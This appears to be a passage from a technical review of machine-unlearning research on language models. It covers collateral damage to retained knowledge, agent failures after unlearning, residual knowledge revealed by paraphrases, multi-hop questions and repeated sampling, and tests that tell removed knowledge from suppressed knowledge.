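KARU, Xu and colleagues' own method, and RULE, an earlier one, both use reinforcement learning, here with an algorithm called PPO. The fluency score measures the variety of word pairs and triples in a model's answers. After unlearning with KARU, the model lost 20 points on related knowledge, while its fluency score rose above the original model's.

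The related-knowledge score measures word overlap with the correct answer, so a refusal counts as a loss. RULE and KARU reward the model for refusing questions about the target, and some of their losses may come from the model also refusing neighbouring questions. In that case, the model could still contain the facts, but users wouldn't get them. Negative preference optimization doesn't train the model to refuse, but its score still fell by 15.5 points.

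### How far the damage reaches

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage spreads through Wikipedia text. They sorted passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. After making a model unlearn one of these 100 sets, they tested it at three levels of closeness:

- Level 1 is the forget set itself, where damage is the aim.
- Level 2 consists of other passages on the same topic.
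- Level 3 consists of passages on the other nine topics.

At each level, they divided the model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted tokens made less likely. In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest at level 1 and lowest at level 3.

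For gradient ascent on Llama, the ratios were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42, or 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88 nats of extra loss per token. Loss on passages about unrelated topics therefore rose more than half as much as loss on the passages the model was meant to forget. The two other methods raised loss far less, with ratios of only 1.05 to 1.65 even on the forget set. Training on a retain set would normally limit the damage to other topics, but gradient ascent ran without it.

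To find out whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and put them to the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent:

| Level | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | −9.3 |
| 2: same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | −3.6 |
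| 3: other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | −2.9 |

Accuracy fell most where perplexity rose most. This is modest support for perplexity as a warning sign, because three results would appear in the expected order by chance one time in six, and the check covers one model and one method.

Perplexity was a poor guide to the size of the loss, however. On other topics it more than doubled, while accuracy fell by less than 3 points. One likely reason is that gradient ascent also suppresses common words, which raises perplexity on any English text, but the model can still answer a multiple-choice question correctly if it ranks the right option above the wrong ones. A rise in perplexity on some topic is therefore a good reason to test the model's knowledge of that topic, but it doesn't measure how many facts are gone. A serious loss is also possible when perplexity rises only slightly, because the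 damage may fall on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

Su and colleagues could also partly predict the spread before unlearning. They trained simple statistical models to predict how much the loss would rise on a set of passages, relative to the rise on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, these models explained 75% to 82% of the variation on topics left out of their training, and 57% to 71% on a tenth topic held back until the end. The most useful inputs compared the passages with the forget set, for example by measuring the distance between their average embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). A developer could use these predictions to decide which neighbouring topics to test.

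### Unlearned models as agents

Unlearning can also damage skills that ordinary questions don't require. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models as agents, which write out their reasoning, call tools, read the results and give a final answer in a fixed format. They taught three models the birth date, address, occupation and employer of 5,000 invented people, then used various methods to make the models forget 1,000 of them. A fact counts as disclosed if it appears anywhere in the agent's run, including its reasoning, tool results and a summary the researchers request afterwards. Unlearning should not change the disclosure rate for the other 4,000 people.

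The degeneration rate is the share of runs that fail to produce a usable final answer. The agent may write something the software can't parse, leave the answer empty or use up its six steps. A clear answer in the wrong format counts as a failure, and so does a refusal that ignores the format, so the rate doesn't measure the quality of the prose.

Before any unlearning, the failure rate was about 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, 37% for Qwen3.5 9B and 0% for Mistral 7B. A Llama reference model that had never learned about the people to be forgotten still failed in 63% of runs. A high failure rate after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of damage unless it is compared with the baseline.

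Yu and colleagues label a result "terminal agent collapse" when at least half the runs fail on questions about either group of people. Across 20 published methods and three models, 32 of the 60 combinations got this label. The label is sometimes misleading on Llama, because the model's failure rate in this comparison was already 50.5% before unlearning. One method got the label after raising that rate by only 2.5 points. The results are clearer on Mistral, where eleven methods raised the failure rate by 77 to 100 points and the other nine raised it by at most 21.5.

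#### Methods that break the agent

Every gradient ascent run failed on all three models. On Llama and Mistral, the method also reduced model utility to nearly zero, so ordinary questions about the facts the models were meant to keep would have revealed the damage.

IDK, a method that trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", caused damage on Llama that was harder to detect. Model utility was 0.900 both before and after unlearning, but the share of failed agent runs rose from 46% to 98%. Testing the model only with questions would have missed this. On Qwen, the same method lowered the failure rate from 37% to 9%.

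The failures may be due more to the form of the training than to forgetting. As a control, Yu and colleagues gave Llama a small set of extra weights trained on questions and answers about other people, with no unlearning. The agent then halted with a formatting error in 92.8% of runs, so training on plain questions and answers can evidently be enough to make a model stop following the agent format.

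One method, MLP-probe, edits activations so that a small classifier no longer recognises them as belonging to the forget set. After this edit, the agent often planned a search for a person correctly but then entered the template's placeholder for a full name instead of the person's name. The search returned nothing, and the agent repeated itself until it ran out of steps. Yu and colleagues found this mistake in 97% of the collapsed runs they inspected.

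#### Methods that erase answers and leave the agent running

With other methods, the agent kept working but lost the facts it should have kept. A method that Yu and colleagues call Cha, which adjusts a small set of added weights, left Llama's failure rate almost unchanged, at 46% compared with 45% before. The disclosure rate fell from 0.682 to 0.175 for people to be forgotten and from 0.737 to 0.183 for people to be remembered. Cha removed about three quarters of the answers in both groups, so it wasn't selective.

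K-Bench's combined score multiplies three factors: forgetting, keeping retained answers and having a working agent. Cha scored 0.344, compared with 0.247 for doing nothing. Its strong forgetting raised the score more than the lost answers lowered it, so a reader who saw only the combined score would have counted Cha as an improvement.

Whether a method breaks the agent or only erases answers can depend on the model. R-LACE, which removes a few directions from the activations, did both kinds of damage. The disclosure rates below give credit for partly correct facts:

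| Model and method | Failed runs | Disclosure, people to forget | Change in disclosure, people to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 46% | 0.769 | |
| Llama, MLP-probe | 100% | 0.000 | −0.797 |
| Llama, R-LACE | 100% | 0.015 | −0.784 |
| Mistral, unchanged | 0% | 0.514 | |
| Mistral, MLP-probe | 100% | 0.000 | −0.541 |
| Mistral, R-LACE | 1% | 0.179 | −0.376 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 37% | 0.769 | |
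| Qwen, MLP-probe | 100% | 0.002 | −0.790 |
| Qwen, R-LACE | 10% | 0.193 | −0.708 |

R-LACE on Qwen is the most misleading case. The agent completed more of its runs than before, but its disclosure rate for people it should have remembered fell by 71 points.

Yu and colleagues changed several methods to fit their benchmark. They replaced R-LACE's procedure for finding directions and left out part of Cha's usual preparation, so the original versions might do better.

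ECO preserved answers about people who were not meant to be forgotten. It leaves the model unchanged and scrambles a person's name before the model processes the question, but only in questions about people to be forgotten. On Llama, this kept the disclosure rate for the other people at 0.737. But Yu and colleagues specified which questions to scramble, whereas a real system would have to identify them itself. The facts also remain in the weights.

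### Results that suggest little damage

When results suggest little damage, it matters what the researchers compared and whether their questions came near the unlearned material. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to existing unlearning methods that pushes forget-set activations away from retain-set activations, so that changes to one group interfere less with the other. They tested it with SimNPO, a simpler variant of negative preference optimization, on Llama 3.2 3B and the TOFU benchmark. Across 13 measures of knowledge, mathematics, coding, truthfulness, common sense and instruction following, adding the term to SimNPO raised 8 scores and lowered none by more than 3.7 points. The largest fall was 6 of the 164 problems in a coding test, which is well within chance.

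Both models in this comparison had already gone through unlearning, so it shows that the extra term did little further harm to general ability, but not how much harm SimNPO had already done. Tang and Khanna's WMDP experiment on the model Zephyr includes a score from before unlearning. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 52.6% with SimNPO alone, to 52.2% with the extra term added, and only to 57.1% with RMU. The original and RMU scores come from RMU's published release, so a difference of about a point may reflect the test set-up.

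The 13 measures also had almost no chance of detecting local damage on TOFU. TOFU asks about invented authors, whom MMLU doesn't cover, and the mathematics and coding tests can only detect broader harm. TOFU's own utility score tests knowledge much closer to what was unlearned because it includes questions about the remaining invented authors. The score was about 0.67 before unlearning, 0.61 after SimNPO and 0.67 after SimNPO with the extra term. These figures come from slightly different runs, but they suggest that SimNPO caused some local damage and that the extra term prevented most of it.

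Judging this model's general ability by its poor prose would have wrongly suggested that the ability was damaged. With the extra term, a gibberish classifier gave its answers to forget-set questions an average probability of 0.59 of being clean text, down from 0.87, but the 13 general scores barely changed.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, took models unlearned with 14 methods and trained them further, to make it harder for an attacker to restore the forgotten facts with a little retraining. This extra step reduces the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy after the step stayed within 3 points of the unlearned model's for 11 of the 14 methods. At 1 billion parameters, the step drove accuracy towards the level of guessing for three methods, so MMLU could detect severe damage in the small models.

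The comparison could still have missed local damage in the larger tests. If 2% of a test's questions lie near the target, getting all of them wrong lowers the total by at most 2 points, which is within the 3-point margin. The comparison also starts from the unlearned models, so it leaves out any damage from the original unlearning.

TOFU's utility score fell much further, from an average of 0.27 to 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter models with the extra step. Yin and colleagues call the loss of utility "benchmark-local rather than general capability", and cite the MMLU results as evidence. But hidden local damage would also produce a large loss on questions near the target and little change on MMLU, so the stable MMLU scores are not evidence that the retained knowledge was undamaged.

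### Repeated unlearning

Requests to remove data can keep arriving after a model is in use, and the damage from each round can add up. Tang and Khanna made Llama 2 7B unlearn four batches of news articles in turn and tested it after each batch on knowledge it should have kept:

| Method | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| SimNPO with the extra term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
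| SimNPO with the term at 0.3 strength | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

Retained knowledge fell by 37% between the first and fourth requests with SimNPO alone, and by 3% with the extra term at full strength. But the full-strength version had the lowest score after one request, and it forgot less of the target material as the requests went on. At 0.3 strength, the model looked almost as good as plain SimNPO after the first two requests, then lost most of its retained knowledge at the third, which a test after a single request would have missed.

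Models that handle both images and text can deteriorate too. Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, made such models unlearn four groups of real-world entities, such as animals, buildings and films. With gradient ascent, the forgetting score for the first group fell from 0.38 to 0.01 after the later rounds. The score rewards clear refusals, so the model may have lost the ability to refuse properly without regaining the forgotten knowledge. They also found that repeatedly changing only the language part or only the vision part could disrupt the connection between the two and make the whole model's performance collapse. Their method trains a separate small set of added weights for each unlearning request and applies it only when a question concerns an entity from that request, so other questions go to the original model.

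## Unlearning: knowledge that remains behind plausible wrong answers

Unlearning can also leave the target knowledge in the model, and the usual forgetting scores may not reveal it. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues scored answers to TOFU's forget-set questions in three ways. The first score is the probability of the original answer. The second, ROUGE-L, is the length of the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the length of the correct answer. The third, a version of TOFU's truth ratio, is zero if wrong answers are on average at least as probable as a reworded correct answer, and rises toward one as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong ones. On all three, a lower score should mean more forgetting.

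| Answer | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, before unlearning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| After negative preference optimization: "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Takashi Nakamura's parents, after gradient ascent: "always always…" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gradient ascent's perfect scores reflect a general collapse of the model. In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model also repeated "always" when asked about an author it should have remembered, a novel by Haruki Murakami, and the city where the Acropolis stands.

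Negative preference optimization (NPO) gets a low ROUGE-L score because its answer is short. It contains only three of the correct answer's fifteen words, "writes", "in" and "English", but "English" is the fact itself. The truth ratio was some evidence that the knowledge remained. A score of 0.34 means that the model still gave the reworded correct answer a higher probability, with the wrong answers on average only about two-thirds as probable.

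English is easy to guess, but some of the other answers are much harder. One question asks for a book by the invented author Xin Lee Williams with a theme like that of "The Town That Drowned". After NPO, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", although the probability of the original answer was only 0.17.

### How lowering one answer raises its rephrasings

A model turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

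p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to one, so lowering one of them must raise others. Real models apply this function to one token at a time, but a toy model that chooses between four whole answers shows the effect more simply. The middle column of results is for training that lowers only the original answer's score, and the last column is for gradient ascent that can change all four scores.

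| Answer | Before | Only the original's score falls | Gradient ascent on all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, with "English" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "She mainly writes in English." | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| "She writes in Mandarin." | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| "She paints landscapes." | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the first case, the three alternatives keep their relative proportions, so the rephrasing gains the most probability, and the model still answers "English" 72% of the time, down from 97%.

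Gradient ascent favours the rephrasing even more. One small step of size η changes the scores by

Δz_original = −η(1 − p_original)

Δz_i = +η p_i for every other answer

Each step pushes up every alternative in proportion to its current probability. At first the rephrasing is seven times as probable as the answer about landscapes, so it gets a push seven times as large, which makes it even more probable at the next step. When the original sentence's probability has fallen to 0.06, the model still answers "English" 96% of the time. NPO multiplies all these changes by the same factor, so in this example the probabilities change in the same way, but more slowly.

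In a real model, the scores all depend on shared weights, so they can't move this freely. But the first alternatives to gain will often be rephrasings, because a model that has learned a fact usually gives high probability to several ways of stating it. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect.

They checked this in two ways. First, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them into the most probable fifth, the next two-fifths and the rest. A judge model rated the most probable answers closest in meaning to the facts to be forgotten. Answers from the NPO model scored only slightly below this top group and above the middle one. Answers from a model retrained without the forget set were much less similar to those facts, so lucky guessing can't explain most of the similarity under NPO.

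Second, they tracked the probabilities of these groups during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most probable alternatives more likely as the target's probability fell. Gradient ascent later lowered the probabilities of all the groups as the model broke down, while under NPO the alternatives' probabilities stayed high.

Their remedy also suppresses the answers the model would give next. It has two versions. BS-T spreads the forgetting loss over the target token and the model's current top predictions. In the toy example, an even mix of the two roughly halves the first upward push on the rephrasing. BS-S samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Both versions made the target and its likely alternatives less probable together.

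The gains on benchmarks varied. When Llama 3.2 1B had to forget 20 authors, a combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.58 after NPO, 0.61 after BS-S and 0.64 for the retrained model. On Zephyr, NPO and BS-S both brought accuracy on hazardous biology questions close to guessing, but MMLU accuracy was 44% after NPO and 54% after BS-S. Li and colleagues also report better similarity grades from the judge, but these are hard to interpret because the judge's instructions define the top grade of 5 both as success at unlearning and as "identical meaning" to the forgotten answer.

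### Teaching a wrong answer over the right one

After unlearning with BS-T, the model answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language with a fluent but false sentence, "Her works are predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect." The BS-S model's answer was partly gibberish. Li and colleagues count the BS-T answer as successful forgetting, but a model could give a false answer whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

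Some methods deliberately teach the model false answers, which *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) calls obfuscation. The paper describes a fact as a relation that links a subject to an object, as "born in" links Wilhelm Wattenbach to Rantzau. Obfuscation adds competing links, perhaps from Wattenbach to Berlin, and leaves the original one in place. The model may then answer "Berlin" to an open question about his birthplace but still pick Rantzau from a list.

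In a method called WHP+, a teacher model writes passages about other people, and researchers replace their names with that of the person to forget. After training on such passages, Llama 3.1 8B gave New York City as Benedetto Varchi's birthplace and described Wattenbach as Chancellor of Germany. The false associations also spread to knowledge the model should have kept. When asked where Rantzau is, the model answered that it is a village in the state of New York, although it is in Schleswig-Holstein.

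Sun and colleagues propose to tell obfuscation from unlearning by the model's uncertainty, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

After real unlearning, the entropy H should be about the same as in a model trained without the fact. If such a model gives equal probability to each of four options, its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. An obfuscated model might put 48% each on the true answer and the false one it was taught, and 2% on each of the others. Its entropy would be only 0.86 nats, and ruling out the false answer would leave the true one far more likely than the other two.

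Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of several hundred multiple-choice questions about each person. The model then refused 92.7% of open questions about those people. This figure partly reflects tuning, because they adjusted the learning rate so that the model would refuse. The method also trains directly for an even spread, so an even spread on similar questions is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than it would be under a method with a different objective.

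### What the model should say instead

Researchers disagree about what a model should answer once it has forgotten something. One option is a plausible substitute, which keeps the text fluent and hides the private fact. Li and colleagues, for instance, accept any answer that sounds natural and differs from the original.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, object that substitute answers deceive users. They call a model dishonest about forgotten knowledge if it confidently reconstructs that knowledge, invents something in its place, or admits ignorance once but not when the user asks again. In one of their examples, a model invented a description of Vioxx after RMU. Vioxx is a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew because of heart risks. A patient might act on the invented description, whereas "I don't know" would send them to another source.

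But a refusal is no better as evidence of removal. A method called IDK+AP, which trains a model to refuse, produced many refusals on WMDP's biology questions while accuracy on the multiple-choice version stayed high. Gu and colleagues therefore also ask a follow-up question after each refusal and multiply two rates:

score = share refused at first × share of those refused again

If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and maintains its refusal on 40 of those 80, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. ReVa starts from a model unlearned with RMU and trains its activations toward a direction associated with refusal. It scored nearly twice as high as the next-best method. A stable refusal makes the model more useful to honest users, but the model could still have the knowledge.

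Even a model's choice of "I don't know" from a list can be misleading. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and some models that gradient ascent had badly damaged chose it often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell toward chance, because the models had favoured a position on the list regardless of what it contained.

A third view is that the model should answer as if it had never seen the data. In TOFU, that often means making something up. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained without the forget set to name an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The model answered Amos Golan, but the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. It also wrote that Ji-Yeon Park's books focus on psychology, when the correct answer is leadership. Both answers have the same subject and relation as the true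 answer and differ only in the object.

TOFU's ideal model is therefore dishonest by Gu and colleagues' standard. A model that was never taught a fact is still the right comparison for measuring residual knowledge, but an admission of ignorance serves users better. Developers can train a model to admit ignorance whether or not it has lost the fact.

A model can also imitate one that was never taught something, even though it certainly still has the knowledge. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) do this with GUARD-IT in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. GUARD-IT compares each question with stored topics from the forget set. If one is similar enough, it rotates the activations away from that topic's direction without changing their length. The weights don't change, so removing the stored directions restores the original model.

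On the TOFU task with two authors to forget, GUARD-IT reached a forget quality of 0.77 with Llama 3.2 1B and 0.92 with the 3B model. A score above 0.05 means the model is considered indistinguishable from one that was never taught about those authors. The model's answers still had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.50 with the true answers, which would be consistent with sentences that keep the subject and relation but change the object. With ten authors to forget, the 1B model's forget quality fell to 0.0014, below the 0.05 threshold.

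Other tests detected a difference even in the successful case. Turani and colleagues tried five methods of telling forget-set examples from examples the model had never seen. For each method, they measured how often a forget-set example looked more familiar than an unseen one. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 0.5. It was about 1.0 before unlearning and about 0.25 afterwards for four of the methods, so forget-set examples now usually looked less familiar than unseen ones. The similarity check also missed 14% of forget-set questions, and the unmodified model answered those.

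As a control, Turani and colleagues kept the similarity check but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. Forget quality was only 0.003 because the instruction left the probability of the true answers largely intact. Overlap with the true answers was still 0.80, so the model apparently often answered anyway, which makes the control a weak test of successful refusals.

### Asking in other words

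Unlearning often works best on the wording used in training. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured how much knowledge remains under other wordings. They taught invented facts to nine small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds. They then applied several unlearning methods and tested the models on paraphrases that neither the teaching nor the unlearning had used.

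For each fact, they calculated

Δ = loss in the unlearned model − loss in the base model

where the base model had never learned any of the facts. They did the same for other invented facts that no model had learned. Suppose Δ is about −3 nats for the facts to forget and about 0 for the others. The unlearned model still finds the first group easier than it should, so it must have retained something about them. If a statistical test found such a difference, Yang and Yeung excluded the unlearned model as not having forgotten.

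They excluded 77% to 87% of the models produced by methods that train on a loss, including gradient ascent and NPO. The common check, which compares an unlearned model with a never-taught one on the wording used in training, would have missed much of this. Models that looked adequate on that check still had a loss on paraphrases 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which makes the supposedly forgotten answers about 17 times as probable as in a model that never learned them. Methods that edit the weights more directly did better on paraphrases but damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep.

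Across 45 combinations of model and seed, the test rejected the model that still had all the facts every time and accepted the never-taught model 44 times. But a model can pass the test without losing the knowledge. Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all its knowledge and only lowered the scores of the supposedly forgotten answers just before output, and it passed in 28 of the 45 combinations.

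A test like this also needs enough facts for comparison. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. After correction for 20 candidate models, the test needs a p-value of 1/400 or less, so it could not have excluded any model, however much the model remembered. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the test excluded 498 of 820 candidates.

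The method doesn't work on TOFU, where it excluded every candidate. Even a model that has never seen TOFU's forget set predicts its answers far better than answers to unfamiliar questions, because it has learned the dataset's style from the remaining authors. Even complete forgetting therefore could not raise the loss to the never-learned level.

### Questions that reach the fact indirectly

A user can also reach a fact through a related one. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" asks for Stephen King directly. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" takes two steps, or hops, because the model first has to identify the book. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generated such questions from facts that Llama 3.1 8B had stated before unlearning, then tested the model after 12 unlearning methods:

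| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average accuracy after unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

The original model did worse on longer questions, but after unlearning, accuracy rose with the number of hops under all 12 methods. Replacing a name in the two-hop questions with an alias raised average accuracy by another 2.4 points, while asking the model to work step by step made almost no difference.

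Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disrupts the route that direct questions take through the network. In the original model, the answer to a direct question about *The Shining* emerged in the middle layers. In the two-hop version of the question, the book emerged in layers 1 to 11 and the author later. The explanation is plausible, but these results don't show which route the unlearned models used.

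The figures also lack a comparison with a model that never learned about these people, which would be very expensive to train for real celebrities. Some correct answers may be guesses, and longer questions may contain more clues, which limits how much knowledge one can infer from the 33.9%. Guessing is unlikely to account for all of it, though, when the answer is a particular name.

An unlearned fact can also be inferred from related facts that the model retains. For example, a model that no longer names someone's sister may still list the same parents for both of them. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected the related facts that a model retained, along with its confidence in each, and used a judge model to assess whether the unlearned fact could be inferred from them. They found that existing evaluations tend to overestimate forgetting.

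### Asking many times

Most unlearning tests always take the most probable token, so they check only one answer per question. Deployed models usually draw tokens at random, and a fact missing from the first answer may appear in a later one. After NPO, a single answer drawn from Reisizadeh and colleagues' model wrongly named geology as the subject of Ji-Yeon Park's books, but at least one of 128 answers correctly named leadership. For a model never taught about the books, even the most revealing of 128 answers wrongly named psychology.

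Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If an answer either gives away the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability p, then

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the fact has a 2% chance of appearing in a single answer (p = 0.02), it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers. Once the model samples the first token of the fact, the rest often follows with high probability.

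Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from Llama 3.2 1B and checked whether they implied the correct one. The table gives the average over all forget-set questions:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never taught the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a two-level variant | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
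| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The model that was never taught the facts still answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries, so most of NPO's 0.745 may be guessing. On a scale where the never-taught model is 0% and the original model is 100%, NPO is at about 31% with one answer and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling reveals more residual knowledge, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

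The same thing happened with news articles. When asked which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, a model that had never been trained on the article also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

RULE-GradDiff is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method also called RULE). During training, it repeatedly samples answers and adds to the forget set those that leak the facts. Its score of 0.041 is the best in the table if the aim is to keep the model from revealing the facts. But the model avoids even the correct answers that a model never taught the facts would guess, so it doesn't behave like one that has never seen the data.

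The results also depend on the sampling settings. When the researchers sampled only from the few most probable tokens at each step, generating more answers revealed little additional leakage on TOFU. An evaluation with such settings can miss leaks that appear in a product with less restrictive ones.

### Comparing the written answer with the logits

A model might still rank the right option first but write something else. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using eight unlearning methods and WMDP's biology questions. They recorded whether the model wrote the correct letter and which of the four letters had the highest logit. If the model wrote anything other than a letter, they scored the written answer at 25%, the expected score for guessing.

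After RMU, only 40% of Zephyr's answers were in the right format. About 40% of those were correct, which gives an overall accuracy of

0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 25% = 31%

The unmodified model scored 66.5%. The 40% score on properly formatted answers suggests that some knowledge remained, although the 31% alone would suggest that almost none did. But the model may have kept to the format mainly on easier questions, so the 40% can't be taken as its accuracy on the whole test.

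Models unlearned with another method, ELM, answered with a letter 90% of the time and also scored about 30%, so formatting can't explain their low accuracy. Across the methods, accuracy from logits closely matched accuracy from written answers, so unlearned models don't generally rank the right letter first and then fail to write it.

However, both measurements depend on how the evaluator words the question. One change to the prompt that left the questions intact raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3% and improved its logits as well as its written answers. The other methods showed no comparable recovery. They may have removed the knowledge, or none of the wordings may have elicited it. Evaluators can use relearning tests and classifiers trained on the activations to look for remaining knowledge without depending on the right wording.

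## How to tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge

Tests of a model's internals are hard to check because nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary unlearned model still holds the knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore built models whose contents were known and tried the tests on those first.

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each of them one fact, a birth city chosen from twelve. The full training data covers 108 of them, and the models later have to forget 48 of those. No model ever learns about the remaining 48. Guessing gets about 8% of the cities right. There are three kinds of calibration model:

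- The present model learned all 108 cities and still has them. It answers every question about the 48 people correctly.
- The absent model had the same training without those 48 people. It gets 2% to 6% of their cities right.
- The hiding model starts as a copy of the present model. Kaleem trains it with NPO to forget the 48 cities, but freezes its lower layers. The activations leaving those layers are identical to the present model's for every input, so whatever they carried about the cities is still there.

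Kaleem made all three from two small models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). Kaleem let only the last layer change in some hiding models, and only the last quarter of the layers in others.

The present model, which certainly held the facts, is also a check on the test software. In an unpublished earlier version of the study, an error shifted the positions at which GPT-2 read its prompts, and the test detected knowledge of only 38% of the cities the present model was later supposed to forget. Without this check, the low result could have been mistaken for forgetting.

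To avoid confusing forgetting with damage, Kaleem compared models that met the same three criteria. Each had to get at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, keep at least 80% of the present model's accuracy on the others, and have a perplexity on ordinary sentences of at most 1.2 times the present model's. The hiding models met these criteria easily. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set never met them. RMU met them only on Qwen3, and two of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 qualified only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 times the present model's.

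### Scores on the known cases

Each test gives each of the 48 people a score. Kaleem compares two models using AUROC, which measures how often a score from the first model is higher than a score from the second. When a model is compared with the absent model, an AUROC of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish them, 1 means the tested model always scores higher, and 0 means it always scores lower.

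The hiding models passed every behavioural test. Their AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 for correct answers to the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 for paraphrases. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* (2026) explains this through information theory. Changing only the decoder, the part of the model that turns activations into words, can leave very little information about a fact in the output. The information in the activations survives because it depends on the rest of the model.

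Kaleem's other tests did separate the hiding models from the absent one:

| Test | Hiding models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

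### The probability of the forgotten answer

The test in the last row is the only one that flagged every unlearned model, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The absent GPT-2 model, which never learned the birthplaces, gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats. The average was −33 or −36 after NPO, and −46 or −28 in the hiding models. On Qwen3, the answer's log-probability was 8 nats below the absent model's after RMU and 23 to 46 nats below it after NPO. Never having learned where someone was born would not explain such a low probability for the true city.

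Part of the drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of answers about people no model had learned about, by 10 to 17 nats. The forgotten answers lost more than that. On Qwen3 the extra drop was between 13 and 32 nats, and on GPT-2 it was between 8 and 10.

The test shows that someone has trained the model against an answer, but not that the model still holds the fact. None of Kaleem's models is known to have learned the cities and then lost them, so we don't know how such a model would score. The two GPT-2 hiding models may also have made all city names improbable when asked about these people, not just the true city. Both still ranked the true city first among the twelve for 14.6% of the people, which is more often than guessing would.

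Kaleem describes Yang and Yeung's gap of 2.8 nats on paraphrases as the same effect, but the forgotten answers in Yang and Yeung's models were too probable rather than too improbable. A difference in either direction therefore distinguishes an unlearned model from one that was never trained on the data.

### Linear probes and the logit lens

Kaleem trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which of the twelve cities a person was born in from the activation at the last token of a question. A probe can wrongly indicate that the model still has this knowledge if it memorises who was born where during its own training. Kaleem therefore trains the probe on some people and tests it on others, so it can succeed only if the model represents "born in Paris" similarly for different people.

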